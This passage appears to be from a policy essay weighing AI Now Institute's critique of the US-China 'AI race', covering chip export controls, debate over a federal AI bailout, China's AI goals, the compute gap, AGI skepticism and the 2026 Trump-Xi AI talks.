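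Export controls are harder to fit into the claim that race policy serves the largest companies, because they lost Nvidia customers. AI Now acknowledged this in its "double-edged sword" passage, with Nvidia as the main example. Much of the industry's anger was about Biden's "diffusion framework," a rule that limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. Nvidia meanwhile promoted "sovereign AI," its name for a country's ability to produce AI with its own data, workers and infrastructure. Governments that accept the idea need chips, and their efforts to compete brought Nvidia some customers. AI Now saw the promotion of sovereign AI as a way for Nvidia to enlarge its market and to protect itself in case the large American cloud companies ordered less. The European Commission, for example, announced €20 billion for "gigafactories" that would each hold about 100,000 AI chips.

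Race advocates split over export controls on chips. Thierer thought the controls were useful in the short term but might speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, and he expected Trump to revise Biden's expansion of them. AI Now described an administration divided between China hawks and officials who wanted to sell American AI around the world. The second group gained influence. The administration dropped the diffusion framework in May 2025, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

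Nvidia took more than three years from the first broad controls to get its way, and it lost sales in the meantime. A defender of Kak's view could point to the eventual outcome, but the delay and lost sales are strange results for a policy designed around the company's interests. The claim is more accurate for American companies that develop AI and run data centers. They get public support under either version of the race, and the controls keep some chips away from their Chinese competitors. How companies that sell the chips fare depends heavily on which race advocates are in charge.

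### The argument over a bailout

More recently, Kak has discussed what happens if the companies cannot pay for what they are building. After the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, she said the government was "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what," according to AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here*. She had told Congress in May that company leaders justify billions of dollars in investment, some of it public, by promising that AI will cure cancer, while the National Institutes of Health, which funds cancer research, faced $4 billion in cuts.

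OpenAI sought government support throughout 2025. Senator Warren's office (2026) lists a March letter in which the company recommended tax credits and loans for builders of AI infrastructure, and an October request to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the wider AI supply chain. In November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for data-center financing. Gary Marcus, in *If you thought the 2008 bank bailout*, quotes her as calling AI "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioning competition with China. AI Now had used nearly the same words in 2023 to describe how race advocates wanted Washington to think.

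Such a guarantee is valuable even if the government never pays out. Suppose a company would pay 9 percent interest on a $10 billion loan, but only 5 percent if the Treasury promised to cover a default. The guarantee would save the company $400 million a year, and taxpayers would carry a risk that is not recorded as spending. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, noted in 2026 that Friar had also said a guarantee would let companies borrow more against each project.

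After an outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sacks promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said that if one company failed, others would take its place, as Tangermann reported in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. A few weeks later, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession." The two statements are compatible because he was willing to let a single company fail but thought a collapse in AI investment as a whole would do the country too much harm. In AI Now's terms, he was treating the industry as "too big to fail."

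Kak and Myers West replied on November 12 with a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* summarizes their case that regulatory changes and public funds were already protecting companies against a retreat by private investors. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the op-ed in a letter that month and raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government so that it would have to be rescued. Kak and Myers West returned to the subject in April 2026 with "The Great AI Grift," written with a third author and published in *The Nation*. Myers West told the Senate in June that a bailout had "arguably already begun."

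"Bailout" is a stretch for most of the support they list. The word usually means a rescue after losses, and Myers West acknowledged that AI companies' revenues were growing quickly in June 2026, though she said the companies were still selling below cost. Federal loans and land made expansion cheaper, which is ordinary industrial policy. The case is stronger on expectations, because if lenders believe that Washington will step in, they charge less and lend more, and the eventual losses are larger. Large technology companies issued $121 billion in new debt in 2025, and Myers West cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $500 billion in AI debt for 2026. Some of this debt is held in separate legal entities, off the companies' balance sheets. In its outlook for the third quarter of 2026, the credit-rating firm Fitch named a correction in the AI market as one of the main short-term risks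 to finance. Myers West asked Congress to investigate the government's support before such a correction, while it can still set terms.

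## Whether the race is real, and whether the critique depends on it

The debate over the AI race combines three separate questions: whether the United States and China compete in AI, whether they are racing toward the same goal, and whether their competition justifies a given policy, such as a moratorium on state laws or a federal loan to a power plant. The two countries could compete fiercely while pursuing different goals, and their competition would not by itself justify abandoning safety tests.

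Kak can grant that China competes hard, and even that it wants what American labs want, and still conclude that the race should not settle AI policy. But the facts about China affect how much she has to show. If China were about to gain a lasting lead in a technology that decides wars, officials might reasonably accept a great deal of consolidation to prevent it. They have less reason to accept it if the American lead is comfortable or China has different goals.

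### What Kak meant by a "race to the top"

Kak used the language of a race in her testimony to Congress and did not call the race imaginary. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript, she said in her opening statement that the "race to win on AI" should deliver "victories first and foremost to the American people," and she asked for a "race to the top rather than the bottom." She took American leadership to mean excellent technology, companies that compete on the merits, and high standards of security and shared prosperity. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, said the country did not want the Chinese to lead in new technologies, and asked how to keep consumers' trust while staying ahead. She answered "Absolutely" and repeated the phrase.

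In her testimony, Kak accepted American leadership as a goal but redefined winning. A few weeks later, *Artificial Power*, which she co-wrote, referred to a "so-called race." The difference may be tactical, since members of both parties on the committee wanted the US to lead, and a witness gains little by disputing her audience's goal. The two positions are also compatible. But accepting that goal lets her opponents ask whether her own proposals advance it.

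The phrase also doesn't specify who is racing. Rules can produce a race to the top within one market by driving out frauds, but between countries this works only if buyers will pay for higher standards. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, gave a reason to doubt that they will. He said companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable running Chinese models but would do it anyway, because the models cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

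### The security case for the race

Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, made the military case at the June 2026 Senate hearing where Myers West listed the industry's subsidies. He pointed to Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in a single night in 2025, and to the Ukrainian drones that hit strategic aircraft deep inside Russia. He argued that countries that master such precise targeting will hold enormous advantages. Governments can also use AI to combine a person's voice, location, purchases and medical records, and he feared that Beijing would use such systems to rule at home and would sell them abroad. Little of this requires AGI, so doubting AGI is not enough to rebut his argument.

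The economic case is closely related. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) is testimony to a House committee, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. The witness said that AI would determine who could lead in virtually all other technologies, and that selling China advanced Nvidia chips would help its military and help subsidized Chinese companies take customers from American ones. Both witnesses thought compute was the main American advantage, and the one that policy could most easily give away.

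CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) adds a moral reason for seeking a wide lead. It expects that near-equality with an uncooperative China would push both countries to lower their standards on matters such as autonomous weapons and human genetic engineering, whereas a large lead would let the US shape the rules. Like Kak, CNAS wants to avoid a race to the bottom, but it relies on American superiority to do so, while Kak relies on regulation.

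Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious version in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace." As Transformer describes it, an "entente" of allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then turn democratic and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. The plan assumes that the allies' lead would last long enough to bargain with, and that a nuclear-armed government would give up its political system rather than resist.

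These advocates were not responding to Kak and do not name her. Feith was mostly arguing against people who want to sell China more chips. He asked Congress to regulate American companies by limiting which chips they could export and requiring chipmakers to build in protections against smuggling. He thought this was consistent with light regulation at home, but he did not argue that a state disclosure law would make the US lose its lead. Kak could accept nearly everything he said about China and still oppose the moratorium. Anthropic partly combined the two positions in 2024, when it wanted tighter export controls and gave California's SB 1047 lukewarm support.

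The security case for subsidies is harder for Kak to answer. If compute decides the contest, data centers and power plants serve national defense, whoever owns them. Her best reply is that a government paying for strategic infrastructure can demand competition, disclosure or a share of the returns.

### Which goal China is pursuing

Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to the House select committee on China in April, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals and government services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. On the Brookings podcast he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within five years. China's main AI plan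 does not mention AGI, and its latest Five-Year Plan includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" toward it.

Spending fits this picture. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan reported, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, which a serious state program to build AGI would probably require.

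But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so they might change if chips became plentiful. Companies' goals can also differ from official plans, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI.

The evidence undermines the picture of two governments racing toward a single goal, but the two countries are still competing. Chan described China as running "several different AI races," in efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. Developers now download Chinese models more than American ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and one Chinese company said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

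If adoption matters most, even larger data centers help less than race advocates suppose, and the rules Kak was defending, on how hospitals and employers use AI, matter more. Those rules would hurt the US if they slowed useful applications, but would help if people avoid technology they don't trust. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, made the argument from trust about self-driving cars at the 2025 hearing, saying that disclosure would speed adoption by giving the public confidence, but he offered no data.

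### The gap in models and compute

Witnesses at that hearing measured the American lead in different ways. Bhargava said many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there." Heather said private AI investment in the US in 2024 was 12 times China's, and that the US had produced 40 state-of-the-art models to China's 15. Thierer said the US had 12 to 14 times as much private venture capital as China. Together the figures suggest that the US had a modest lead despite far more investment, although they exclude Chinese state spending.

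By 2026 analysts more often described the gap in months. Chan said in April that the best Chinese models trailed by several months or more. Edelman said in June that the answer could be three, six or 18 months, depending on who was asked. In late November Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could reach nine months. Bhargava had told Congress that models change every three to six months, so a nine-month lag could amount to three generations.

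The gap in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, studied satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated that it had roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, and thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

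The Horinger figure compares one site with another, so it does not give China's share of the world's compute. Chinese companies also use chips that Huawei did not make. Feith cited an estimate that smuggled American chips provided about a third of China's compute through 2025, and other companies rent chips in data centers abroad.

This helps to explain how Chinese labs stay within months of the leaders with so little hardware of their own. Another explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Feith called it "the mass IP theft of the AI age." Chan also wanted to stop it, but said it could improve models only so much and did not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese labs had published real innovations. Neither estimated how much of the progress came from distillation. In *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, Parekh (2026) wrote that in November Washington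 and the American labs moved to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation all at once, which may show how much Chinese labs depended on them.

If Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models, faster American progress also speeds up China. Giving up regulation to move faster would then produce a smaller lead than its supporters expect, and guarding the models would do more to preserve that lead. The compute gap also supports the argument in Astral Codex Ten that the US could adopt safety rules without losing its lead. But critics of the race can't use the gap to show that all race policy was needless, because export controls helped create it.

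DeepSeek is a harder case for AI Now. *Artificial Power* says that DeepSeek's R1 matched the leading American models "without anything like the scale US firms rely on," and cites this as evidence that building bigger models is a choice. Representative Harshbarger suggested at the hearing that it was misleading to cite DeepSeek as proof that compute no longer mattered. She was right about the frontier, where a shortage of compute has held Chinese labs back. But the demand for Chinese models shows that companies can make useful ones far more cheaply, as AI Now argued.

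### AGI as a "mythology"

Kak and her co-authors were also skeptical of the race's goal, AGI. They wrote that an "AGI mythology" kept investment flowing and hid "the shallowness of today's AI models." They cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They also said that two well-known tests, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, measured only a "very narrow ability" to answer closed-ended questions.

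AI has advanced enormously since then. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best model scored 8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, according to Phan and colleagues' original paper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent using tools. The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

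High scores on narrow tests don't show that the tests were broad. The proof is stronger evidence against AI Now's position, because Claude had no known answer to retrieve, and the institute had cited scholars who held that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. The survey is less affected, because it asked whether scaling up current approaches would be enough for AGI, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. Edelman thought in June 2026 that one could argue a form of it already existed. But the survey no longer supports calling the models shallow, and the claim that companies were overselling what AI could do is now much weaker.

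Kak's own remarks to Congress were more careful. She said "the receipts don't exist yet" for AI curing cancer, and that nobody had explained how superintelligence would get past the scientific hurdles. Proving a theorem doesn't refute her point, because a cancer drug still has to work in patients.

The question of who benefits still applies if AI is powerful. In the same chapter, AI Now wrote that power would be "further concentrated if AGI ever were achieved." A few companies that control a powerful technology have power over everyone who needs it, whereas a useless technology would only waste money. AI progress has therefore strengthened Kak's argument about consolidation while weakening her argument about hype. It has also strengthened Feith's case, since falling behind is worse when the technology is powerful.

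### Critics with other objections

AI Now blames the race partly on people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. It argues that by describing AI as all-powerful, these people encourage the idea that the US must keep it from China, and so contribute to increasingly strict export controls. Transformer's history provides some support for this, since it names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among the people behind the Biden administration's controls.

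But fear of AI can also lead people to oppose the race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction." He worries that it could become self-fulfilling, with each country speeding up because it believes the other has. They could also lose the cooperation they need to control dangerous systems. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, saw a small example at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the American AI Action Plan's talk of "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety guardrails in China.

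Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, objects on other grounds, arguing that the two countries are following different paths. Chan's evidence supports him. Edelman comes closer to Kak. He described the race as largely a "rationalization of policy" in the US, but thought it was a more genuine part of policy in China.

If Beijing announced a crash program to build AGI, Kahl's objection would be much weaker. Ó hÉigeartaigh could no longer call the race a fiction, though he would have more reason to fear it. Kak could still ask which companies got the money and what the public got in return. Her objection would weaken if compute became cheap and many companies owned it, but the other two objections would not.

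### The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments spent much of 2026 discussing limits on a technology they were also competing over. The first round of talks, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi's acceptance of the term fits poorly with the view that China's leaders care only about applications, but it doesn't show that China has a research program to build superintelligence.

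Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the meeting, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over them continued. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work.

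CNAS had rated the chances of cooperation as low on military AI and only slightly better on catastrophic risks. An understanding that nobody can verify is weak evidence against that forecast. But the talks show that two governments can compete in AI and consider restraints on it at the same time, which makes it harder to argue that the race rules out regulation at home. The talks have less to do with Kak's concern about corporate power. Before the September meeting, Stan expected the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple to attend the state dinner for Xi, so some of the companies with the most at stake in the race were close to the talks about limiting it.
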